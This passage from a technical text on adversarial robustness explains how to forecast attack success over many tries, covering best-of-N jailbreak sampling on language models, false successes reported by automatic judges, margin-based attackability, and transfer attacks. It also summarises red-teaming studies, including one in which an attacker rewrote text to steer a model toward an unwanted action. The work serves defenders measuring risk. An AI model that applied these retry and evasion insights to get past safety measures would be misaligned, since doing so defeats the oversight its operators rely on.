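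Finally, an attacker may only need the classifier to abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation just inside the certified radius can make the top two classes almost equally probable, so that the smoothed classifier abstains most of the time. The certificate remains true because the classifier never returns the wrong class, but the attacker still gets past the system if it lets through items on which the classifier abstains.

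## Predicting success over many attempts

An attacker who fails can often try again. The three-input classifier from the first section mislabels 7.5% of randomly perturbed copies of its input. An attacker who sends a single copy will probably fail, but sending 30 gives a 90% chance that at least one is mislabeled. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed.

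If every try succeeds with the same probability $p$, and the tries are independent, all $N$ of them fail with probability $(1-p)^N$. The chance of at least one success is

$$S(N) = 1 - (1-p)^N$$

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attacker with a 1% chance of success per try. The chance of succeeding at least once rises to about 60% after 90 tries and 98% after 400, although the classifier has not become any weaker.

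Retrying an attack only helps if the result can change. Most spam filters classify the same message the same way every time, so the spammer has to vary the message. Language models generate text partly at random, so an identical request can fail once and succeed later.

The predicted success rate also depends on how success is counted. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts an attack as successful only if every try works. If each try works independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $N$ work is $p^N$, which falls as the number of tries increases. With a 90% chance per try, at least one success in ten tries is practically certain, but all ten succeed only 35% of the time. A spammer needs only one copy to get through, while a sticker meant to fool a car may have to work on many video frames in a row.

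### When some inputs are harder than others

The formula overestimates success if $p$ is an average over inputs that differ in difficulty. Suppose half of a spammer's messages get through on 20% of tries and the other half never do. The average is 10%, so the formula predicts near-certain success after 100 tries, but half the messages will still be blocked.

A Beta distribution is a convenient way to describe such differences. It has two parameters, $a$ and $b$, and a mean of $a/(a+b)$. When $a$ is small, many inputs have a success probability close to zero. To find the share of inputs that withstand all $N$ tries, we average $(1-p)^N$ over the distribution:

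$$1 - S(N) = \int_0^1 (1-p)^N\, \frac{p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}}{B(a,b)}\, dp = \frac{B(a,\, b+N)}{B(a,b)} = \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)} \cdot \frac{\Gamma(b+N)}{\Gamma(a+b+N)}$$

Here $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole, and $B(a,b)$ is $\Gamma(a)\Gamma(b)/\Gamma(a+b)$, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The $N$ failures only add $N$ to the exponent of $(1-p)$, so the integral has the same form as before with $b+N$ in place of $b$. For large $N$, the last fraction approaches $N^{-a}$, which gives

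$$S(N) \approx 1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, N^{-a}$$

For a spam filter with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 5$, the average chance of success per try is 0.5/5.5, or 9.1%, but about a quarter of the messages have a chance below 1%. The constant $\Gamma(5.5)/\Gamma(5)$ is 2.18.

| Tries per message | Beta model, exact | Beta model, large-$N$ form | If every message had a 9.1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | not valid | 9.1% |
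| 10 | 43.2% | 31.0% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 78.7% | 78.2% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 93.1% | 93.1% | 100% |

Getting 95% of the messages through takes about 1,900 tries each under the Beta model, compared with 32 if we ignore differences in how easily each message gets through. The easy messages get through early, so the ones still blocked are mostly hard. A message that has already failed 100 times has, on average, a 0.47% chance on its next try. With $a = 0.5$, the spammer needs four times as many tries to halve the share of messages still blocked.

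### Fitting the law to a small test

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this law on jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a language model answer a request it should refuse. The researchers combined three attack methods, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini, both now old) and two automatic judges into 12 settings. In each setting they made 10,000 tries on each of 159 harmful requests, enough to measure the success rate after 1,000 tries reliably. They then predicted that rate from 100 randomly chosen tries per request, and repeated this five times.

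To fit the model, they counted the successes $k_i$ in $n$ tries on each request and chose the $a$ and $b$ that made all the counts together most probable, using

$$P(k_i) = \binom{n}{k_i} \frac{B(k_i + a,\; n - k_i + b)}{B(a,b)}$$

This allows for luck, so a request with no successes in 100 tries can still have a small chance on the next one. Their best version takes the success rate after $n$ tries directly from the test and uses the fitted $a$ only to extend it:

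$$S(N) \approx 1 - \left(1 - S(n)\right)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{a}$$

For the spam filter, a measured 78.7% after 100 tries gives 93.3% after 1,000, close to the exact 93.1%.

Feng and colleagues' predictions were off by 1.66 percentage points on average. A simpler method, which used each request's measured success rate as its true rate, was off by 12.04 points. Its predictions were too low because it counted every request with no successes in 100 tries as one that could never succeed.

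The Beta predictions were also too low in nine of the 12 settings, and a low prediction is more dangerous for a defender than a high one. In the worst case, the true rate was 88.6%, while the Beta method predicted 82.5% and the simpler method predicted 67.0%. The Beta distribution failed a statistical test of fit in that setting and two others. Half of the true rates were above 97%, so a forecast that leaned high would also have done well in those settings.

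An owner can also use the law to estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. From 200 tries per request, Feng and colleagues predicted that three of the attacks would reach 95% success after 466, 382 and 197 tries. The measured numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

A test with one try per input can also rank attacks wrongly. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another on a single try but overtook it after 15 tries. A larger $a$ means the success rate grows faster with more tries (the paper states the reverse in one place), so two attacks with the same average success rate on a single try can have very different rates after many.

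The test doesn't need many tries per input if there are enough inputs. In a simulation with 10,000 tries in total, the estimate of $a$ was most precise with about ten tries on each of 1,000 inputs. A spam filter can score a message in a fraction of a second, so the test is quick to run on one.

### Other forecasts from small tests

An older method plots success against the number of tries on logarithmic scales and extends a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, explain why this often fails. The points on the line all come from the same tries, so they aren't independent, and some are much noisier than others. The early slope may also not last. Suppose the share of inputs still unbroken after $N$ tries is

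$$\frac{0.8}{N} + \frac{0.1}{N^{0.1}}$$

Success is then 10% after one try and 84% after ten. Extending a straight line through those two points on a log-log plot of the unbroken share against the number of tries predicts 99.5% success after 1,000 tries, but the true figure is 94.9%. The first term dominates early but soon vanishes, and later success depends on the slow second term, which the first ten tries barely measure.

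Kazdan and colleagues had already used the same Beta fit as Feng's team, but made more of their attempts on the inputs that had yielded the fewest successes. On mathematics problems, programming problems and jailbreaks, their method was more accurate than line fitting, which sometimes predicted success rates above 100%. The method is not specific to attacks, and *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) uses it to predict how often a model will get a reasoning question right at least once in five or ten samples.

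These power laws in $N$ come from the hardest inputs. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved that the unbroken share falls as $N^{-a}$ only if the density of per-try success probabilities behaves like $p^{a-1}$ near zero. On any single input, the chance that all tries have failed falls exponentially with $N$. The average over inputs falls more slowly because the inputs still unbroken are increasingly hard. Llama 3 8B, one of the models they studied, had no such tail of very hard inputs. Every request succeeded within the tries allowed, and the attack success rate rose faster than any power law predicts.

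Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead forecast how likely the worst of many new inputs is to produce a bad outcome. They estimate the probability $p$ that each test input produces the outcome, take the ten highest values and assume that $-\ln p$ for the worst input shrinks by a constant factor each time the number of inputs grows tenfold.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 inputs typically has a $p$ of 0.1% and the worst of 1,000 has 1%. Then $-\ln p$ has fallen by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If it falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in inputs, it will reach 2.05 at 100,000 inputs, so the worst of those should succeed about 13% of the time.

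Jones and colleagues used 900 inputs to predict the worst result among 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. That is accurate enough to help spot a problem before release, but with a forecast of 1%, the actual value could still be anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

### Hard inputs that a small test can't see

After 100 tries, a tester usually can't distinguish an input that breaks once in 1,000 tries from one that never breaks, because the first will show no successes 90% of the time. The 3/n rule from the previous section puts an upper limit on the success rate but can't show that it is zero. Suppose 90% of inputs break easily and the other 10% are all of one of these two kinds. After 10,000 tries per input, almost 100% of inputs will have broken if the hard ones break once in 1,000 tries, but only 90% if they never break. A test with 100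 tries per input gives nearly the same result in both cases.

A plain Beta model assumes that every input breaks eventually. Kazdan and colleagues show the effect with an artificial set in which half the problems succeed on 30% of tries and half are impossible. The true success rate can never exceed 50%, but with too few tries on the impossible half, the fit predicts more. Feng and colleagues suggest adding a share $\pi$ of unbreakable inputs:

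$$S(N) \approx (1-\pi)\left(1 - \frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}\, N^{-a}\right)$$

Estimating $\pi$ is hard because the small test can't distinguish unbreakable inputs from very hard ones. An owner can calculate the forecast with $\pi$ at zero and again with $\pi$ equal to the share of inputs that never broke. If the two forecasts would lead to different decisions, the test needs more tries on the inputs that never broke.

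### Attackers who learn, and models that change

All these forecasts assume that tries are independent and have the same chance of success. An attacker who studies each failure can do better. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026) proves a limit that still holds for such attackers. If no try can succeed with a probability above $p$, whatever happened in earlier tries, then the probability that at least one of $N$ tries succeeds is at most $1-(1-p)^N$.

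The $p$ in this limit is the success rate of the best possible try, but a test with random variations measures the average rate. If average tries succeed 1% of the time and the best kind 20%, an attacker who makes ten tries has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once with average tries and an 89% chance with the best kind. To measure $p$, the tester would have to search for the best try, and might not find it.

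Defenders can also learn from failed attempts. In *LaCache* (2026), a study of attacks on systems that store and reuse a language model's answers, a single attempt succeeded about 0.5% of the time, and at least one of 50 attempts succeeded 19% of the time. This matches the formula for independent attempts because the simulation drew them at random. A 50% chance of success would take about 164 attempts, which would be much easier for ordinary monitoring to spot, according to the paper.

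Blocking can put a ceiling on success. If each failed try has a probability $c$ of getting the attacker permanently blocked, even unlimited tries succeed with a probability of only

$$\frac{p}{p + c - pc}$$

With $p$ at 1% and $c$ at 2%, that is 34%. An attacker who can cheaply open new accounts escapes this limit.

A forecast also applies only to the system that the tester measured. Feng and colleagues stress that $a$ and $b$ describe one set of inputs under one combination of attack, model and judge. Retraining a spam filter changes which messages are hard, and so does a change in what spammers send. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) points out that companies often update their models without notice, so an owner who rents a model may not know that it has changed. The obvious precaution is to repeat the small test after every known update and on a schedule in between.

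### Judges whose mistakes add up

A person or program has to decide whether each attempt succeeded. For a spam filter, it's easy to see whether a message got through, but harder to tell whether the altered message would still work as spam. If the changes have turned it into nonsense, letting it through is not an error.

Each failed try gives a judge another chance to wrongly report success. If it does so on a share $f$ of failed tries and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false success in $N$ failed tries is $1-(1-f)^N$. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with $f$ at 1% and 50 tries per input, the judge would report a 39.5% success rate for an attack that never works.

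Judging mistakes most distort the results for hard inputs, on which the forecast depends. Suppose the spam filter from the Beta example is tested with a judge that never misses a real success but has a 1% false-positive rate. Every message then appears to have a success rate of at least 1% per try, which hides the messages whose true rates are near zero. After 100 tries per message, the judge reports that 92% of messages have succeeded, when the true share is 79%. To keep false successes below 5% of unbroken messages over 100 tries, the judge could be wrong on only about one failed try in 2,000.

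Nguyen and colleagues showed how much the choice of judge matters. They gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, without any jailbreak. With a single try per request, the success rate was 0% under all three automatic judges. The researchers then repeated each request 100 times and counted it as a success if any answer passed the judge.

| Judge | Requests with at least one success in 100 tries |
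|---|---|
| A search for standard refusal phrases | 100% |
| A classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| A language model following written criteria | 50% |
| A researcher's informal reading | about 42% |

Some of the answers that passed the phrase search were incoherent. The last two rows suggest that much of the increase was real, although the informal reading had no fixed criteria and the researchers ran the experiment only once.

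The choice of judge can also reverse an attack's ranking. Nguyen and colleagues compared eight attacks on three models. One ranked first under the phrase search, with a 96.0% success rate, but last under the written criteria, with 2.7%. Many of its apparent successes only restated the request.

Larger studies have also found that judges report too many successes. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models against eleven attacks and found that automatic judges tended to flag safe answers as unsafe. The measured share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% without an attack to 18.65% under attack. If a judge wrongly flagged 5% of safe answers, those errors would make up four to five percentage points of each figure.

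*A Coin Flip for Safety* compared several automatic judges with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance on average. The judges are probably more accurate on ordinary answers, since people labelled only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful. But repeated-sampling attacks select such answers, and the study found that these attacks benefited disproportionately from judges' mistakes.

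The study corrects a reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of reported successes that are real. If the reported rate is 80% and half of the reported successes are real, the corrected rate is 40%. This works only if the tester measures precision under the same attack and the same number of tries, because each extra try is another chance for the judge to mistake a failure for a success.

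Checking the reported successes by hand is safer. It is often practical, because an input needs only one confirmed success to count as broken. The tester should keep trying after the judge reports a first success, since that one may be false and a real one may come later.

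## Predicting which inputs and models will be fooled

A thorough attack takes too long for a classifier's owner to run on every input the classifier receives in use. Several faster methods are designed to predict the result without running the full attack on the target.

| What to predict | Method | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs are easy to attack | The gap between the model's top two scores | One ordinary run of the model |
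| | A trained detector | Attacks on other models |
| How often attacks on a text model succeed | Regression on features of its training data | Attack results for many other models |
| How well attacks transfer | Comparing gradients | The gradients of both models |
| | Comparing the model with surrogates | Several surrogates, and the internal activity of every model |
| Which wrong label a machine will give | Asking people | The images and some possible labels |

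### The margin as a predictor

The margin needs less extra computation than any other predictor because the classifier already computes its scores. Nobody knows the correct class when the classifier is in live use, so the owner has to use the gap between the two highest scores instead. This gap equals the margin whenever the classifier's answer is right.

Suppose an attack can change any one score by at most $\eta$. In the worst case the top score falls by $\eta$ and its closest rival rises by $\eta$, so

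$$m(x+\delta) \ge m(x) - 2\eta$$

and the label survives if the margin is more than twice $\eta$. *FragileFlow* (2026) includes a short proof. With a margin of 3 and an $\eta$ of 1, for example, at least 1 is left. The trouble is that nobody knows $\eta$ for a deep network, and it differs from one input to the next.

Margins are also useless for comparing models. *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization* (2026) points out that scaling up a network's final layer widens every margin without moving the decision boundary. Within one model, though, margins may still correctly rank inputs by how easily they are fooled.

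Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a model margin-consistent if it does. With $d^*(x)$ as the smallest change that alters the answer on $x$, and $m$ as the gap between the top two scores, every pair of inputs must satisfy

$$d^*(x_1) \le d^*(x_2) \iff m(x_1) \le m(x_2)$$

The three-input linear classifier from the first section is margin-consistent, because under the maximum norm the distance is always the gap divided by 6 (unless an input value hits the end of its range). Ngnawé and colleagues proved that if ranking inputs by gap gives the same order as ranking them by distance, then for any perturbation budget some cutoff on the gap perfectly separates the attackable inputs from the safe ones. They also proved that this condition is necessary, because if two inputs are in the wrong order, no cutoff works for a budget between their distances.

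Limiting how steeply the scores can change doesn't guarantee that images with wider score gaps are harder to attack. Suppose the gap can change by at most 10 per unit of distance. One image could have a gap of 2 and lie 0.3 from the boundary, while another has a gap of 1 and lies 0.5 away. Both cases are consistent with the limit, but the image with the wider gap is easier to attack because it is closer to the boundary.

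Ngnawé and colleagues tested whether real networks are margin-consistent, using adversarially trained networks, mostly from RobustBench, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. They estimated each image's distance to the boundary with FAB, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, and used Kendall's correlation to compare the ranking by distance with the ranking by gap. This correlation is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. It reached 0.86, so about 93% of pairs were in the same order. Using the gap, they could identify attackable images well at a budget of 8/255.

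Two CIFAR-10 networks were exceptions, with weaker correlations and many more false alarms. Both were trained with methods designed to push the decision boundary away from the training images. Two cases are too few to conclude that the training methods were the cause, but they show that an owner has to check margin consistency on the actual model. When a network lacks it, a small extra model can learn a substitute score from the network's internal features, and Ngnawé and colleagues report that this worked for both exceptions.

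The check requires an attack, and FAB fails badly on some models. On these networks, its robust accuracy estimates differed from AutoAttack's by an average of 1.3 points for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100, so the distances are probably sound. After the check, forecasting takes very little computation. An owner can attack a small part of the test set, find the gap that best separates the successfully attacked images from the others, and count how many of the remaining test images lie above it. This does not help with an undefended network, where almost every image can be successfully attacked at the usual perturbation budgets.

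A more elaborate score may predict little better than the margin alone. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examined 84 trained networks and found that the images whose labels flipped under perturbation were mostly those with small margins. The paper also tested predictions of which unaltered images the networks got wrong. Adding measures of how the scores changed under perturbation improved these predictions by 0.003, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

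### Starting margins and outcomes

Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, found a much sharper pattern in a commercial model that reads a text and picks one of three permitted actions. The attacker controlled part of the text and could revise it up to 24 times, using the model's probabilities as feedback. The starting margin was the probability of the safe action minus the probability of the action the attacker wanted. An attack counted as successful if the model picked the action the attacker wanted in at least three of five fresh runs.

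| Starting margin | Attacker's words sit inside a longer text | Attacker's words are most of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 or less | 12 of 12 succeeded | 1 of 1 |
| More than 0.1 | 1 of 468 | 4 of 29 |

All 18 successful attacks were among the 33 cases with the lowest margins, out of 510. This is a strong result, but it somewhat overstates how well the margin predicts success. Nine of the 18 attacks worked before any revision, so their low margins mostly reflect that success. All 13 successes in the first column involved the same attacker goal. Wu and Lim also looked for the pattern after the experiment and didn't test it on new cases.

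A wide margin gave less protection in the second column. In each of the four wide-margin successes, the attacker had written at least 85% of the text and could presumably move the probabilities further. The $\eta$ in the formula above accounts for this. An attack succeeds when it can move the scores far enough to use up the margin, so an owner can't predict whether it will succeed from the margin alone.

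Margins also can't show that an input has already been attacked. In the three-input example, the original gap was 0.1 in favour of the correct class. An attacker who uses the full budget of 8/255 changes it to 0.088 in favour of the wrong class. A rule that sends inputs with narrow gaps to a reviewer would treat the two inputs almost identically. An attacker with a larger budget could give the wrong class a wider gap than the correct class originally had.

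### A trained attackability detector

Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, trained a detector to recognise attackable images for a network it had never seen. It works as follows:

1. Take three known networks and find the smallest one-step attack that fools each of them on each image.
2. Call an image attackable for a network if a change of less than 0.05 is enough (about 13 brightness levels out of 255), and robust if it takes more than 0.39.
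3. For each network, train a small classifier to predict "attackable" from the network's internal representation of the image. Train another to predict "robust".
4. On new images, average the three predictions and use the result for a fourth network.

The simple alternative assumes that an image is attackable when the network's confidence in its answer is low. The table compares the methods by F1 score, which is 1 for a detector that finds every image of the stated kind with no false alarms.

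| Images to find | Dataset | Confidence of the known networks | Confidence of the target | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable on the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.693 | 0.681 | 0.683 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.845 | 0.851 | 0.874 |
| Attackable on all four networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.660 | 0.643 | 0.682 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.792 | 0.827 | 0.831 |
| Robust on the target | CIFAR-10 | 0.501 | 0.502 | 0.435 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.134 | 0.161 | 0.385 |
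| Robust on all four networks | CIFAR-10 | 0.030 | 0.090 | 0.251 |
| | CIFAR-100 | 0.026 | 0.074 | 0.565 |

Raina and Gales conclude that their detector beats measures of uncertainty. It did so in every comparison on CIFAR-100, and on CIFAR-10 for images that behaved the same way on all four networks. For the target network alone on CIFAR-10, plain confidence was slightly better at finding attackable images and clearly better at finding robust ones. The detector has no access to the target, so it misses whatever is peculiar to that network.

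The gains in finding attackable images are small, and F1 scores are hard to interpret without knowing how common those images are. If half of all images are attackable, a detector that labels every image attackable gets an F1 score of 0.67. The detector's main advantage is in finding images that resist attack on every network.

The label "robust" needs some caution here because the attack used to assign it was weak. Stronger attacks at 8/255 fool ordinary CIFAR-10 networks on more than 99% of images, so few of these images would withstand one. With eight-step PGD and lower cutoffs, the detector still performed best on images that had the same outcome on all four networks, but its F1 score for robust images fell to 0.048 on CIFAR-10 and 0.233 on CIFAR-100. I would use the detector to decide which images to attack first, but not to decide that any image can go untested.

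This study and the one by Ngnawé and colleagues seem to disagree about whether a model's scores reveal an input's distance to the boundary. But this study used the confidence of ordinary networks, while Ngnawé and colleagues used the score gaps of adversarially trained ones, which may well track distance better.

### Forecasts from the training data

Dang, Le and Le (2024), in *A Curious Case of Searching for the Correlation between Training Data*, and robustness, tried to predict how vulnerable a text classifier will be before anyone trains it. They drew many small training sets from nine public text collections, including news, product reviews and questions to a bank. They trained a language model on each, attacked the result with four standard methods that alter characters or swap words, and recorded the average attack success rate. A random forest, which averages many decision trees,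 then learned to predict that rate from 13 features of the training set:

- five describe how the texts cluster and how far apart the classes lie, once another model has turned each text into a list of numbers
- three describe the labels: the number of classes and two measures of how unevenly the examples fall into them
- four count words: the shortest, average and longest text, and the number of different words
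- one is the error rate of a small, quickly trained classifier.

For collections outside its training data, the forest's predictions were off by an average of 4.5 percentage points for BERT and 4.4 for RoBERTa, two older language models often used for classification. For new samples from collections in its training data, the errors were 3.7 and 2.5 points. When Dang and colleagues trained the forest on results from three language models and tested it on a fourth, the average error was between 4.5 and 7.5 points.

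The method was 30 to 193 times faster than training a model and attacking it. In one case it took 153 seconds instead of 4,808. These figures exclude the time needed to build the forest, which requires training and attacking many models first, so the method saves time only for someone who needs many forecasts.

Models trained on data with more distinct words tended to be more robust, while those trained on data with more classes tended to be less robust. The paper is less clear about class separation. One caption links well-separated clusters to greater vulnerability, while the main text links a high value of a standard separation index to greater robustness. The forecasts were poor for tasks with more than ten classes.

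Nine collections are a small basis for claims about new ones, however many samples come from each. A spam filter's messages may not resemble any of them. The forecast also describes a typical model trained on given data, under four fixed attacks, so it can't reveal a flaw in the owner's particular model or predict the result of an adaptive attack. Dang and colleagues recommend it as an additional tool, which seems right. It could help someone choose between two training sets, but the owner would still need to test the finished model by attacking it.

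### What makes an attack transfer

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived three quantities that influence whether an attack on a surrogate also fools the target. Let $g$ be the gradient of the target's loss at some input, and $\hat g$ the gradient of the surrogate's. With a Euclidean budget of $\varepsilon$, the best attack on a roughly linear surrogate is a step of length $\varepsilon$ along $\hat g$. If the target is also roughly linear near the input, its loss rises by

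$$\Delta L \approx \varepsilon\, \frac{\hat g \cdot g}{\|\hat g\|_2} = \varepsilon\, \|g\|_2 \cos\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. A white-box attacker can step along $g$ itself, which makes the cosine 1.

The first quantity is the size of the target's gradient, $\|g\|_2$, which limits the damage from any small step, whichever surrogate the attacker uses. The second is the alignment between the surrogate's and target's gradients, $\cos\theta$, which is the share of the white-box damage that the transferred attack still causes.

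The three-input classifier shows the effect of alignment. Its weights are (2, −3, 1) and its margin at the example input is 0.1, so a white-box attacker needs a change of Euclidean length 0.027 to flip the answer. An attacker using a surrogate with weights (1, −1, 2) needs 1/0.76 times as much, or 0.035, because the cosine between the two sets of weights is 0.76. With a budget of 0.03, only the white-box attack succeeds.

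The third quantity is the variance of the surrogate's loss at the attacked point, taken over different training sets drawn from the same source:

$$V = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat L^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\hat L\big]^2$$

If retraining the surrogate on fresh data would change its loss a lot, the attack has probably exploited a quirk of one training run that the target is unlikely to share.

Demontis and colleagues tested these ideas on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with classifiers ranging from linear models to neural networks. Within each type of classifier, simpler versions had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's, and simpler surrogates with steadier losses usually worked best.

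The three quantities have limits as predictors. Gradient size and loss variance are comparable only between models trained by the same method, so a linear model with larger gradients than a neural network isn't necessarily more vulnerable. It is also easy to make a model's gradients smaller without making the model more robust, as the earlier example of gradient masking showed. The first two quantities require the target's gradients. The owner has these, but an attacker usually doesn't and can then estimate only the third.

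### Predicting one transfer, and predicting the average

Katzir and Elovici argue in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) that this last limitation makes transfer a poor method of attack. An adversarial example transfers only if the target's decision boundary also runs between the original input and the altered one. The position of that boundary depends on the training data, the learning algorithm and the random numbers used to start training, and an attacker can't know those numbers. They therefore consider it practically impossible to predict, without the target's parameters, whether a given example will fool it.

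The setup favored the attacker, because the surrogate and the 100 targets had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting weights. An adversarial example fooled an average of 8% of the targets on handwritten digits and 36% on CIFAR-10. Matching attacks made on two surrogates that also differed only in their starting weights had the same outcome on a target 80% of the time, but mostly because both failed. Without the examples that fooled no target, agreement fell to 27%.

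A further test targeted random forests, and the digit examples fooled them 74% of the time. But how well an example fooled the forests correlated only weakly (0.24) with how well it fooled the neural networks. Testing an attack on one kind of model in the laboratory is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will work on another kind.

Katzir and Elovici conclude that attackers who can't risk failing will avoid transfer attacks. Their example is a traveller trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system, for whom even an 80% chance of success is too low. The argument is persuasive for the traveller but less so for a spammer, who loses almost nothing when a message is blocked.

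Their experiments also probably understate how well attacks can transfer. The attack they used stops very close to the surrogate's boundary, and Demontis and colleagues note that examples that fool the surrogate with high confidence tend to transfer better. Transfer was also less chaotic than the argument suggests. For handwritten digits, the share of targets fooled typically varied by only 2 percentage points between adversarial versions of the same image, compared with 18 points across all adversarial images. An attacker who can choose the starting image could therefore pick one whose adversarial versions tend to transfer well.

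The owner's problem is easier because an average can be predictable even when individual cases aren't. If each of 1,000 examples independently has a 36% chance of fooling the target, the number that succeed will be between 330 and 390 about 95% of the time.

Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose a way to estimate such an average. Nobody can test every surrogate that an attacker might build, so the target's owner selects a few using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks respond to the same inputs. The selection includes at least one surrogate very similar to the target (a score of about 0.55 or more) and at least one very different (0.35 or less), preferably with five or more in all. The owner then attacks the surrogates, tries the resulting inputs on the target and estimates the overall risk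 by regression.

The framework is a proposal with no reported experiments. It relies on an earlier paper, *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025). Klause and Bunzel measured how well attacks transferred between 20 image networks, then trained a decision tree to predict the success rate from each pair's similarity and the number of layers in both networks. The table compares the tree's squared error with the error from always guessing the average.

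| Attacks | Change in squared error | Predictions within 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box, targeted | 99% lower | 96% |
| Carlini–Wagner (a white-box method), targeted | 98% lower | 91% |
| All white-box, targeted | 15% higher | 3% |
| All attacks, targeted | 2% higher | 8% |
| All attacks, untargeted | 25% higher | 4% |

The tree did very well on two groups of attacks, but over all attacks it did worse than guessing the average. Even the good results may have little to do with similarity, because the tree could have learned which networks are easy to fool. Klause and Bunzel split the pairs of networks at random, so nearly every network in the test pairs had also appeared in the training pairs, and the number of layers may be enough to identify a network. A fair test would hold out whole networks, since an owner wants a forecast for a new network.

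Some of the underlying figures are also odd. Several attacks succeeded 92% to 94% of the time after transfer, while attacks on the network they were made for averaged 87%. The suggested thresholds are also hard to meet, because similarity scores among the 20 networks ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57, with an average of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.05. If the scores were roughly normally distributed, only about four of the 190 pairs would pass each threshold.

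Using varied surrogates is still sensible, whether or not the regression is sound. An attacker can pick the surrogate that works best, so the owner should report the highest success rate among them along with the average. Since the owner has the weights, they can compare these rates with that of a white-box attack at the same budget. If transferred attacks succeed more often than the white-box attack, that is a well-known sign of gradient masking.

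### People as forecasters

The best evidence that experienced staff might be able to foresee a classifier's mistakes is Zhou and Firestone's finding, mentioned earlier, that people can guess a machine's label for an adversarial image more often than chance. The finding held across eight experiments on five sets of images, even for patterns that other researchers had called unrecognisable to humans.

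Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed earlier data on how often people agree with a machine's labels for adversarial images, and ran five experiments of their own. They traced much of the agreement to the choice of images and answer options. Agreement varied widely between images, and people showed no agreement with the machine at all for some well-known methods of making them. People can guess the machine's label more easily when the image keeps some visible trace of the machine's class and the alternative is obviously wrong.

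Choosing between two labels is also far easier than a reviewer's job. If a machine has 1,000 classes, someone who picks its label over a random alternative 75% of the time would rank about 250 other labels above it on average. They would rarely name the machine's label without being shown the two options.

The people in these experiments were shown adversarial images and had to guess the label. A reviewer has a different task, which is to work out which of thousands of ordinary-looking inputs the machine will get wrong. Above-chance guessing of labels doesn't show that people can do this, and the low error consistency between people and machines suggests that they can't do it well.

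It makes more sense to ask reviewers what they see and use measurements to predict which inputs will fool a model. Reviewers should label each input before seeing the model's answer, so that it doesn't influence them. If the model has passed a check for margin consistency, its owner can send reviewers the inputs with the narrowest gaps between the model's top two scores, since these are the easiest to attack. Reviewers also need a random sample of the other inputs, because an input that has already been attacked may have a wide gap.

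## Judging the whole system and deciding whether to deploy

A classifier's mistake does harm only if something acts on it. If a mail filter passes a malicious attachment, a second scanner may still catch it, or the recipient may never open it. To turn an attack success rate into an expected loss, the system's owner has to trace what happens after a wrong answer. The owner needs that estimate to compare the cost of preventing wrong answers with the cost of tolerating them.

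### From a wrong label to a system failure

The effect of a wrong label depends on what reads it.

| Use of the label | When a wrong label becomes a failure |
|---|---|
| A program acts on it directly, for example by opening a gate | Every time |
| It determines which check comes next | When the input skips the check that would have caught it |
| A rule combines it with other evidence | When the other evidence is also wrong, or too weak to outweigh it |
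| A person reads it as advice | When the person agrees with it or doesn't look |

If the system has other checks, the chance that an attack does harm is

$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{attack}) = P(\text{fooled} \mid \text{attack}) \times P(\text{other checks miss it} \mid \text{fooled})$$

The last term should be the other checks' miss rate on inputs that fooled the classifier, which can be much higher than their ordinary miss rate. Suppose an attack fools a classifier half the time, and a second model misses 10% of ordinary bad inputs. Multiplying these rates suggests that 5% of attacks get past both. But if the second model was trained on similar data, many attacks will probably transfer to it. If it misses 80% of the inputs that fooled the first model, 40% of attacks get past both. A different kind of check, such as a spending limit or a phone call to the customer, is less likely to fail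 on the same inputs.

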